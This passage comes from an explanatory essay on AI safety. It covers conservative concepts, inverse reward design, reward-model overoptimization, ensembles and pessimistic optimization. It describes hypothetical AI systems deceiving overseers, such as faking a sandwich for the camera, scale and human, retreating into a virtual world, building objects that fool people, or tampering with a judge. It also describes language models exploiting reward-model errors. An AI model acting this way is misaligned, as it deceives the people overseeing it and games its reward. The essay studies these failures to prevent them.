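The more accurate networks rejected more unknowns, as Vaze and colleagues would predict, but still accepted almost two-thirds of them. DINOv3 has 22 times as many parameters as EVA02-L but did hardly any better. Some of the gain over ResNet50 may come from the larger networks' training data, which had many more images and may have included some of the "unknown" classes. Vaze and colleagues raised this concern about one of their own networks.

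These photographs are unusually hard because they had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. On older benchmarks, EVA02-L accepted between 1.2% (for a set of plants) and 48.2% of unknown images. On NINCO, whose makers had checked every image for known objects, it accepted 16.9%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each benchmark after seeing the results, which an engineer facing truly unknown inputs can't do.

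Training on stand-in unknowns, such as images from extra classes, can help, but success on small benchmarks may not carry over to large collections. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that train a network to respond weakly to the stand-ins. In large collections, some stand-ins closely resemble known classes, so the network learns to respond weakly to those classes too. A plain classifier with one extra "other" class avoided this problem and did better. Another approach trains without unknowns and packs each known class into a tighter cluster, which leaves more of the feature space free for rejection. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 4.7% from a refinement of this approach.

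Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained larger improvements by giving the system names for things outside the known classes. They used vision-language models, which measure how well an image matches text. The system rejects an image that matches any of these other names better than the names of the 1,000 known classes. With only the known names, their best model accepted 71.8% of the unknown images. They then asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each class, such as similar breeds or species. This produced about 19,600 more names and lowered the figure to 51.3%. With the 522 correct names, the figure fell to 6.0%.

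This model's features could therefore distinguish most of the unknown objects from the known ones, so it can't have accepted the unknown objects mainly because it lacked suitable features. It needed the right alternatives to compare them with, much as the tank classifier needed a hypothesis about tanks as well as one about brightness. But the correct names came from people who had already identified every object in the benchmark.

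## The burrito and the screwdriver: proposals for conservative concepts

Unlike an open-set detector, which judges inputs it is given, a system that makes things needs a concept of what to make. If that concept is too loose, the system can satisfy it by making things nobody wanted. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that is meant to make screwdrivers and learns the concept from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, perhaps given as 3D scans. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which the system might make because they are cheap and easy to produce.

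The smallest possible concept avoids this problem but is useless. It accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training data, and the system can't copy any of them as precisely as the scanner measured them, so it would conclude that it can't make a screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues want a concept in between, so that the system makes "a pretty average screwdriver".

In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, applies the idea to a very early proposal to align AI by training it on smiling faces as examples of what it should bring about. He worries that a powerful system would turn all the matter within reach into molecular smiley faces, because it could make far more of those than of real smiling people. A conservative concept might accept only the smiles of humans who are experiencing pleasure. The system could still produce those by giving people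 heroin, so Yudkowsky considers the conservative concept closer to the intended goal but not a solution.

A modest test is to show an AI five burritos and five other things, then have it make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the negative examples contains botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that fits the examples need not exclude it. The designers could add a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a negative example, but the AI might still accept one containing ricin and, once that was excluded, one containing radioactive iodine. Yudkowsky hopes that a narrow concept can replace this list of dangers. The five good burritos contain no poison, so a rule that stays close to them might exclude even poisons that nobody thought of.

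Taylor and colleagues find problems with the obvious methods. If engineers train an ordinary classifier and build whatever it accepts most confidently, they will probably get an edge case, because the training data contain few edge cases labelled as negative. In generative adversarial training, one program makes objects while another tries to distinguish them from the real examples. This rewards close imitation, but detecting a difference can be much easier than removing it. If the system lacks the exact shades of paint used on the training screwdrivers, the second program can always identify its objects. The system could instead match the examples only on their most important features, but the program that extracts those features may treat strange objects as good matches.

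### Odd numbers, primes and the size principle

Yudkowsky illustrates the trade-off with a guessing game. One person has a set of numbers in mind, and another asks whether each of seven numbers belongs to it. The answer is yes for 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no for 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is also simple and more conservative, and "primes from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated but narrower still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest rule, but it isn't simple, because it just lists the numbers that got a yes.

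Probability theory can sometimes justify a preference for narrow rules. Suppose a learner considers these four rules, with the first limited to numbers up to 100, and gives the simpler ones a higher prior probability. Suppose also that the four positive examples are random draws from the true set. A set with |h| members produces any particular sequence of n draws with probability (1/|h|)ⁿ, so the examples are more probable under a smaller set that contains them. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

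| Rule | Members | Prior probability | Probability after four random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers up to 100 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.503 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 0.099 | 0.453 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.043 |

If the true set is the odd numbers up to 100, the chance of drawing these four examples is one in 6.25 million. If it is the odd numbers from 3 to 19, the chance is one in 6,561. The learner finds the probability that a new number belongs by adding the probabilities of the rules that include it. This gives about 0.96 for 7, 0.50 for 9 and 0.001 for 21.

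But in Yudkowsky's game the second person chose which numbers to ask about, so the positive examples aren't random draws. All four rules predict the seven answers perfectly, so the answers leave the prior probabilities unchanged, and 21 belongs with probability 0.6. Navarro, Dry and Lee discuss these two extreme assumptions about where examples come from, called strong and weak sampling, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*. The learner can't infer from answers to queries that the concept is narrow, so the designer has to impose narrowness separately.

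Showing an AI some burritos is somewhere in between. The designer deliberately picks good examples of the concept, but only from the burritos at hand, so the size principle may favour "burritos from this shop". In the tank parable, it would favour "Soviet tanks on sunny days" over both "Soviet tanks" and "sunny days". A detector with that concept would miss every tank under a cloudy sky, which could be disastrous, but a system that makes burritos can safely avoid making unusual ones, even if some would have been good.

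The size principle narrows the concept further as examples accumulate. If twelve draws in a row came from the same four numbers, the probability that 7 belongs would fall to 0.12.

### Three possible definitions

The most literal definition of a conservative concept is the smallest set that fits the data. In the number game, this is just the list of positive examples, so the designer has to limit which kinds of set the learner may use. One option, which Tenenbaum uses, is a box that sets a minimum and a maximum for each feature. The learner picks the tightest box that contains all the positive examples. For the glued joint, the tightest box is the range from 0.2 to 0.35.

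If the true concept is a box, the tightest box around the positive examples lies inside it, so the learner never accepts a negative, though it may reject some positives. The argument that gave a sample size for thresholds also works here, with one strip along the inside of each of the box's 2d faces, where d is the number of features. With (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ) positive examples, the tightest box rejects at most a share ε of future positives, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten features, 5% error and 99% confidence, about 3,040 positive examples are enough, and the learner needs no negative ones.

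The tightest box becomes too small when there are very many measurements. With 10,000 screwdrivers in the training data, a new one has a 2 in 10,001 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum on any one measurement. If the measurements are independent, a box with 1,000 of them accepts 82% of new, normal screwdrivers. With 10,000 measurements it accepts 14%, and with 100,000 it accepts about two in a billion. Real measurements are correlated, which raises these rates, but a detailed 3D scan may contain millions of them.

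A box can also be too large if the true concept has another shape. Suppose the example burritos contain chicken cooked either for a long time at a low temperature or briefly at a high one. The tightest box around these examples also includes chicken cooked briefly at a low temperature, which may be unsafe to eat.

Taylor and colleagues also suggest defining the conservative concept as everything that is unambiguously positive. In KWIK terms, that is everything all the plausible hypotheses accept. For boxes, this gives the same answer as before, because the tightest box is exactly the region shared by all the boxes that contain the examples. In the number game, the result depends on which rules count as plausible. If all four do, the learner accepts no new numbers. If the learner ignores rules with a probability below 1%, the result also depends on how the examples were chosen. When they come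 from queries, the rule that only lists the examples has a probability of 0.1%, so the learner ignores it and accepts the primes from 3 to 19. When they are random draws, that rule has a probability of 4.3%, so the learner again accepts nothing new.

One commenter on the Arbital page proposes a simple classifier that is penalized much more for false positives than for false negatives, for example 100 times as much. As in Chow's rule, the best choice is the one with the lower expected penalty. If a candidate is a true member with probability p, the expected penalty is 100(1 − p) for accepting it and p for rejecting it, so the classifier should accept when p is above 100/101, or about 0.99. An ordinary classifier with equal penalties follows the same kind of rule with a looser threshold of 0.5. In the number game with queries, the proposed classifier accepts 7, which has a probability of 0.999,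 and rejects 9, which has a probability of 0.9. With random draws it also rejects 7, and would accept it only if the penalty for false positives were at most about 22 times the penalty for false negatives.

A weight of 100 may be far too low for poison. If serving a poisoned burrito is a million times worse than refusing a good one, the threshold is 0.999999, and few learners can estimate probabilities that accurately. Raising the weight also doesn't help with dangers that are missing from the training data. If no training example contains poison, a rule that accepts poisoned burritos produces no false positives in training, so its penalty for them is zero whatever the weight. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in reply to another commenter, who had summarized the proposal as a simple classifier that avoids false positives. He says that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives,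 but that here the training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about.

All three definitions depend on how the learner describes a burrito. If the learner's features or hypotheses don't distinguish poisoned burritos from safe ones, it can't exclude the poisoned ones without excluding the safe ones too.

### Real burritos and pictures of burritos

A poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one on camera. Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to define its concept of a burrito by the causes of its sensory data, as represented in its world model, rather than by the data themselves. Even a narrow concept of burrito images would still accept a perfect picture of a burrito.

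Taylor and colleagues sketch how a system might learn such a concept. Suppose engineers train a system to put a sandwich in a room, using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button whenever there is food in the room. The training data fit this goal, but they also fit the goal of fooling the camera, the scale and the person. The system could put a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, place a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button.

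In their sketch, a human first puts a real sandwich in the room, and the system records the state it believes the world is in as G. It then scores any other state S by

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

where φ summarizes a very detailed state in a few numbers. The closer the summary of S is to the summary of G, the higher the score. The system chooses φ so that the summary is good at predicting future observations. The real sandwich and the fake one look the same for now, but moving the camera would expose the photograph. Their summaries should therefore differ, and the fake should score worse.

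A system could defeat this by plugging its sensors into a virtual world in which every future observation matches a real sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change slowly over time. Just before entering the virtual world, the system could still back out and observe that the room has no sandwich, so the summary of that moment is far from the summary of G. If φ changes slowly, the summary is still far from G's a moment later, and the virtual sandwich scores badly. They say the idea needs much more theoretical and experimental work.

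### Conservative plans

An AI might make an ordinary burrito by dangerous means, so Yudkowsky extends conservatism to planning. A conservative planner would buy ingredients from a shop and cook them, as people usually do, rather than build molecular machines to assemble the burrito. In another example, an AI watches human players run around in a computer game and then has to move a box across a room. The AI can fly, but a conservative plan would keep it on the ground because the players stayed there.

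Conservative planning could limit the damage when another safety measure fails. Suppose the designers try to restrict the AI's impact, but a loophole in their measure makes it attractive to turn all the matter within reach into pink cars. The plan would probably include steps like taking stars apart for materials. Nothing in the approved examples resembles that, so a conservative planner wouldn't do it automatically.

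Sometimes an unusual step is the best choice. For instance, assembling the burrito with molecular machines might have fewer side effects than any ordinary method. The AI could then flag the step and ask a user to check it. Flagging works like outputting ⊥, with the user supplying the label. It lets the AI use new methods, but it depends on the user being able to judge them, and a cook probably can't tell whether a design for a molecular machine is safe.

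Yudkowsky warns that a powerful search might also find loopholes in the definition of "conservative". In response, he considers treating a plan as unusual if it is the only conservative option with some special property the AI is looking for. But every event the AI plans is already special in that the AI planned it.

### The most probable burrito

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) commented that he found another approach more natural. The AI would keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing possible, which could be very strange. He added that both his approach and Yudkowsky's need a good distribution over meanings.

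Yudkowsky replied that the two approaches may not be equivalent. Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale. An AI that maximizes the probability might remove every trace of staleness and go on to make something fresher than any real burrito. It would stop only if one of its hypotheses were that a burrito can be too fresh. It might also learn to model how humans recognize burritos and build a weird object whose appearance makes people absolutely certain it is a burrito.

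Whether the most probable choice is also a conservative one depends on which hypotheses the learner considers. For the glued joint, a learner that considers only upper limits on temperature is as certain about 0, where the glue cracks, as about 0.35. If it also considers lower limits, it is certain only between 0.2 and 0.35, so the most probable choice is conservative. Yudkowsky allowed that maximizing the probability might be conservative in practice if the AI considers enough hypotheses, but he thought building in conservatism directly might be easier for systems not far above human ability.

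Three days later, Christiano distinguished two situations. In the first, designers hope that the AI will extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as they intended. He said he felt hopeless about this. In the second, a burrito is whatever a process that people can actually run would identify as one, given enough time. The AI then only has to avoid mistakes about what this process would identify as a burrito. If a simple concept of "definitely a burrito" exists, a good learner will find and use it, because the process will approve the results. Designers therefore don't need a special method for making concepts conservative.

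Yudkowsky thought that the judge would be harder to build than the conservative concept. It would have to detect every poison that people could detect given enough computing power, and the AI must not be able to tamper with its ratings. Christiano replied that this depends on whether the judge must be extremely powerful or only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. If the judge has a 1% chance of checking each burrito, it can use 50 times as many resources as the maker on each check and still use only half as many on average. He thought the modest judge was more likely to be enough, but he wasn't sure. He called finding a strategy for the judge the biggest open problem for his approach.

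Random checks are good at correcting recurring mistakes but much less useful against rare, catastrophic ones. If one burrito in 1,000 is poisoned, a judge that checks a random 1% of burritos has a 1% chance of inspecting that one before someone eats it. For such cases, the maker still needs its own way to recognize when it is unsure.

### Extending a concept to new situations

A conservative concept excludes unfamiliar cases. Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI would rather have an AI extend its concepts to those cases correctly. He calls this concept extrapolation and discusses it in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP. Physicists did something similar when relativity replaced Newton's physics. Their new concept of energy wasn't quite the same as the old one, but was clearly its successor.

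One of Armstrong's test problems uses photographs of smiling people with "happy" written on them and of unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. An AI that learns from these pictures can't tell whether its goal concerns the faces or the words. The difference matters if the AI later gains the ability to change the words. Armstrong wants it to notice that one feature can change without the other and to produce both goals as candidates.

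*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that trains several classifiers to fit the same labelled examples. It then finds the unlabelled examples from the new setting on which the classifiers disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree on those more confidently. For example, if two classifiers are assumed to disagree on at least 10% of 1,000 unlabelled images, the algorithm might pick 50 images that only the first should accept and 50 that only the second should. A person can then choose between the trained classifiers by labelling a few examples.

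The algorithm's results depend on how often it assumes the concepts will disagree in new data. Daniels and colleagues tested it on six image or text datasets in which two concepts matched perfectly in the training data. When the concepts disagreed on 10% of the new examples, the version that assumed at least 10% beat all the other methods. The version that assumed at least 50% did poorly at that rate but was the best when the true rate was 50% or more. If the concepts never disagree in the new data, the algorithm can't use those data to tell them apart.

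*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea on a simple platform game. An agent earns a reward for collecting a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the training levels but can be anywhere in the test levels. A baseline that kept moving right, with some random jumps, got the coin in 55.5% of levels. The trained agent got it in 59.1%, and sometimes kept jumping against the right-hand wall when the coin was to its left.

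The new agent explored 50 of the changed levels without receiving any reward, then produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A version that maximized the average of the two got the coin in 65.4% of levels. When a human looked at a picture for each goal and picked the right one, the agent reached 71.7%. This is a clear improvement, but Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent would do if it trained on the true reward in the changed levels, so it's unclear how many of the remaining misses came from the wrong goal and how many from the game's difficulty.

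In the interview, Armstrong describes asking a human as a stopgap for current systems. He considers getting the right goal onto the list of candidates a bigger challenge. Once it is there, an AI could also pursue a conservative mixture of the candidates, for example by maximizing the sum of their logarithms. Suppose an AI can't tell whether it should make people happy or make videos of happy people. It has a budget of 100, a video costs 1 and making a person happy costs 10. If it maximizes the plain total, it produces 100 videos and no happy people. If it maximizes the sum of the logarithms, it spends half the budget on each goal and produces 50 videos and five happy people.

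This kind of conservatism is looser than accepting only what is acceptable under every hypothesis, because half the budget may go to a worthless goal. It also fails when the candidates are direct opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of one goal of always keeping his bank balance high and another of keeping it low after a certain point. Armstrong answered that a sudden reversal should count only if there is some evidence for it, and called the conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method".

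### Is "conservative" well defined?

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts form a natural category. One difficulty is that how narrow a concept is depends on the features used to describe it. Suppose a learner has seen two screwdrivers, one 10 cm long and 1 cm thick, the other 30 cm long and 3 cm thick. If it draws the tightest possible box around them using length and thickness, it also accepts a screwdriver 10 cm long and 3 cm thick. If it draws the tightest possible box using length and the ratio of length to thickness, it rejects that screwdriver, because both examples have a ratio of 10.

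Yudkowsky returned to the idea in a list of safety principles that he wrote for a work of fiction. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* describes them as principles for an AI that should carry out a single task without destroying the world. According to the list, which *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces, an AI that can solve a problem with an ordinary banana shouldn't use a genetically engineered one. It should look for an unsurprising solution, but not the least surprising one, which may be strange in other ways. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although a typical sequence has about 60. The system should therefore avoid both extremes, but the list doesn't include a way to measure what lies between them.

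*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives more exact definitions. A concept is conservative if it never includes a case that doesn't belong. It is helpful if it includes at least one case outside an "easy set" that humans can judge perfectly. Suppose an algorithm could always find a concept that is both. Every new case the concept included would belong, so engineers could add those cases to the training data and run the algorithm again, extending the concept a little further each time. According to the post, such algorithms would generalize either not at all or very far, even to cases where people haven't yet decided what their own words mean. This seems implausible, but the post doesn't prove it impossible.

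Commenters on *Implications of automated ontology identification* point out gaps in the argument. Repeating the process can't create information that wasn't in the original data. If two possible concepts fit all the labels but disagree about a new case, a safe learner must answer no to that case, however many rounds it runs. The process can also go on forever without making much progress. One commenter imagines an essay classifier that learns in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It keeps accepting new cases but never learns to judge a harder essay.

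The post also argues that an AI can't know where to stop extending a concept unless it knows what people value. Suppose a surgical robot replaced a dog with its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog wouldn't harm it this way, and nobody would mind if the robot mirrored a diamond. The AI would have to know which of these changes matter for which objects.

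A conservative concept could avoid the problem by rejecting every mirror image, since none of the training examples was one. It would also reject some harmless diamonds, but that is a minor loss. However, every new dog differs from the training dogs in some way, and the concept can't reject all of them. The designer has to decide which differences count, perhaps without knowing that molecules have a handedness. Another commenter replies that a planner doesn't need an answer for every strange case, as long as it can find some plan whose result is clearly acceptable. Such a plan probably exists for a burrito, because people make ordinary burritos every day. It's less clear that one exists for tasks nobody has done before, such as finding a cure for a disease, where any successful plan must include something new.

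## What happens when an optimizer searches the accepted set

The main objection to conservative concepts comes from Yudkowsky himself. In Arbital's entry on the idea, he warns that even a simple, conservative concept may include dangerous members, and that a powerful search for the highest-ranked member may find one. If designers rely on conservatism for safety, they need a concept that contains no dangerous members.

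A very accurate filter can still accept many bad candidates. Suppose a filter wrongly accepts one in every million bad candidates, and a system searches a billion candidates, of which one in 10,000 is good. If the filter accepts all the good ones, the accepted set holds 100,000 good candidates and about 1,000 bad ones. A random choice from this set is bad about 1% of the time. But a system that looks for the cheapest accepted candidate may pick a bad one every time, for instance if the bad ones cost less because they lack an expensive safety feature.

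The shape of the accepted set can also cause problems, because the set can include points far from any example. The box learner accepts everything between the lowest and highest value it has seen for each feature. Suppose it has seen 1,000 examples with 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of 1,000 values is about 3.24 on average, so the box runs from roughly −3.24 to 3.24 in every feature. Its corners are therefore √100 × 3.24, or about 32 standard deviations, from the centre. Typical examples are about √100 = 10 away, and rarely more than 2 nearer or farther.

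The box accepts about 82% of new, normal examples, so ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. But an optimizer that gains from making every feature larger will choose the corner of the box where every feature is largest. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's related observation that an optimizer often sets variables that its objective omits to extreme values.

A rounder shape removes the corners but leaves a similar problem. A ball of radius 12 accepts more than 99% of normal examples. Inside it, the same optimizer sets every feature to 1.2, which is normal for a single feature. But the average of 100 independent features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so an average of 1.2 is 12 standard deviations from normal. Yudkowsky suggests that a system might stay near the centre of the approved cases instead. But the centre is also unusual, since typical examples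 lie about 10 away from it.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

An optimizer would be less dangerous if it treated its objective as uncertain in situations where nobody had tested that objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to robots that maximize a reward function. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalize it. A robot that maximizes her reward function as written may drive through lava to save time.

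Inverse reward design treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she wanted. The reward for a path is w·φ, where φ records how much of each terrain the path crosses and w gives the value of each terrain. The robot assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that produces good behaviour on the training maps. If her true weights are w, the probability that she would write a particular reward is proportional to

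exp(β w·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average terrain the robot crosses when it follows that reward in training, and β stands for how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w.

No training path crosses lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero, and w·φ̃ is the same whatever value w gives to lava. The robot therefore can't learn anything about lava from what Alice wrote, which is as consistent with a reward that punishes lava severely as with one that ignores it.

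The robot draws a sample of possible weights and picks the path whose worst-case reward is highest. Say a short route takes 10 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes 14 steps. Each step costs 1, and in the sampled weights lava is worth +20, 0 or −20. On average lava is worth nothing, so a robot that maximizes the average reward takes the short route. In the worst case the short route scores −30 and the detour −14, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

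Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the easier version, the robot had a feature that identified lava. In the harder one, the robot saw each square as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than the literal one in both versions. Both robots did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. The cautious robot did worse because the labels weren't a linear function of the 50 numbers, which made it harder to infer which rewards the designer might have meant.

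The robot did much better when it took the worst case separately for each step than for a whole path. Taking it for each step lets one sampled reward penalize lava and another penalize some other hazard, whereas taking it for a whole path requires a single sampled reward that penalizes every hazard at once.

This robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect the robot will need to ask its designer about such cases. The method also needs at least one candidate reward to be close to the true one. If the robot describes terrain only by its red, green and blue values, a linear reward probably can't express what Alice wants. All the sampled rewards might then score a dangerous square as safe, just as every threshold wrongly predicts that brittle glue will hold.

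### Searching harder against a learned reward

Developers of language models often show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. They then adjust the language model to get high scores from the reward model, or generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. In both cases an optimizer searches for responses that score highly under a learned concept of "good".

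Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this search gets more intense. To avoid the expense of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of "true" quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its choices. They then optimized responses against the smaller models and checked them with the large one.

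They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which says how far a probability distribution has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in true quality follows the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Quality rises to a peak at d = α/(2β), then falls, and is back where it started at d = α/β. That is twice the value of d at the peak, and so four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at n = 32, the formula would put it back at its starting level at about n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

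Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d). On this curve, quality peaks and then falls back to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline. Penalizing KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

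Simple noise in the scores can't explain why quality falls. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality, so harder selection still helps. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse in the region the search moves into. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to favor longer answers, because they were better in its training data, and keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

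More data allows more search, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. With a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on √(ln M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%.

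Their result also suggests that the number of candidates worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, M, because the KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1 and the useful limit on it grows as ln M. A search through a billion candidates might therefore need something like a billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also cite a related model by Marklund and colleagues, in which an agent that optimizes an objective over a large enough space of outcomes causes a catastrophe with high probability.

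### Ensembles and the errors they share

A KWIK learner abstains when its remaining hypotheses disagree. Engineers can do something similar by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrusting responses on which the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

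Suppose the five models give one response scores of 10, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and all give another response a 3. The first has the higher mean, 3.6, because one model overrates it. The lowest-score rule ranks the second response higher, 3 to 2. So does the variance rule, since the first response's variance is 10.24, and subtracting half of that from its mean leaves −1.52, while the second response keeps its 3.

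In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons, the improvement reached about 75%. As n grew, quality did not fall under either cautious rule, but it did under the plain mean when labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall in quality but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented the fall with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

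In those experiments a larger model supplied the preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and got less encouraging results. They compared ensembles whose members shared pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from general text) with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. On summaries of Reddit posts, they used a larger reward model to judge how often the response chosen by best-of-n beat one from the original model.

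| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining helped because it made the models' errors more varied. But reinforcement learning still found errors that all five models shared. In one task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's responses were lists. Summaries became twice as long when the reward was for general quality. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

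Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles are good at showing uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. All the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction there, so their agreement is not evidence that the answer is right. The optimizer moves the responses into that region.

Adding members to the ensemble can't fix this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the result of optimizing its mean score approaches the result of optimizing the average score of all the models the training process could produce. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, so quadrupling the number of members halves it. If the average score of all those possible models is biased, say towards lists, an infinitely large ensemble has the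 same bias.

### Making the optimizer pessimistic

The effect of a single overrated response depends on how strongly the optimizer favors high scores. Under the usual KL penalty with weight λ, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the harm from reward errors grows exponentially as the errors grow or the penalty shrinks.

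Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1 point while scoring every other response 0. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the probability of the harmful response rises to about 2%. Halving the penalty to 0.05 raises it to 99.8%.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses much more heavily. Under this penalty, a response's probability rises linearly with its score, not exponentially. With the same two penalty weights, and the common convention of including a factor of one half in the divergence, the harmful response would have a probability of 11 or 21 in a million. The drawback is that an excellent but rare response also gets only a small boost.

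Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, applies this penalty without retraining the language model. It generates many responses and accepts each one with a probability that depends on its score. Huang and colleagues prove that, past a certain number of responses, generating more never makes the algorithm's results worse, whereas the results of best-of-n eventually deteriorate. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of responses grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall.

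They also prove a limit on every algorithm of this kind. In the worst case, the algorithm's true reward falls short of a good target policy's by at least ¼√(Cε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error and C measures how rarely the original model gives the target's responses. If the target is a single response that the original model gives 1% of the time, C is 100. With a typical error ε of 0.05, the shortfall is then at least 0.125, on a scale where the best reward is 1 or more. If the original model gives the response once in 400 times, the shortfall is at least 0.25. So although pessimism can avoid much of the harm from searching too hard, it can't reliably find good responses that are rare under the original model.

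Other recent work builds the pessimism into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar responses. A policy trained on the result did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas the penalty usually helps with an ordinary reward model. *GARDO* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but adjusts it according to how uncertain the reward is. It deals with image generators that, when rewarded for text that software can read, learn to produce legible text but worse images.

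*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) subtracts a penalty based on how far a response's features lie from those of ordinary responses, relative to how much those features normally vary. If one feature normally varies by 2 and another by 0.1, a change of 1 counts as 0.5 in the first and 10 in the second. KWIK linear regression uses a similar test of how well earlier inputs cover a new one. Because the penalty doesn't depend on disagreement, it may catch shared errors that an ensemble misses, but it can only detect changes that show up in the features.

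### Is rejecting easier than classifying?

Florian Tramèr studied whether adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to cause an error, are much easier to detect than to classify correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), he proved that anyone with a good detector could turn it into a good classifier, given unlimited computing time.

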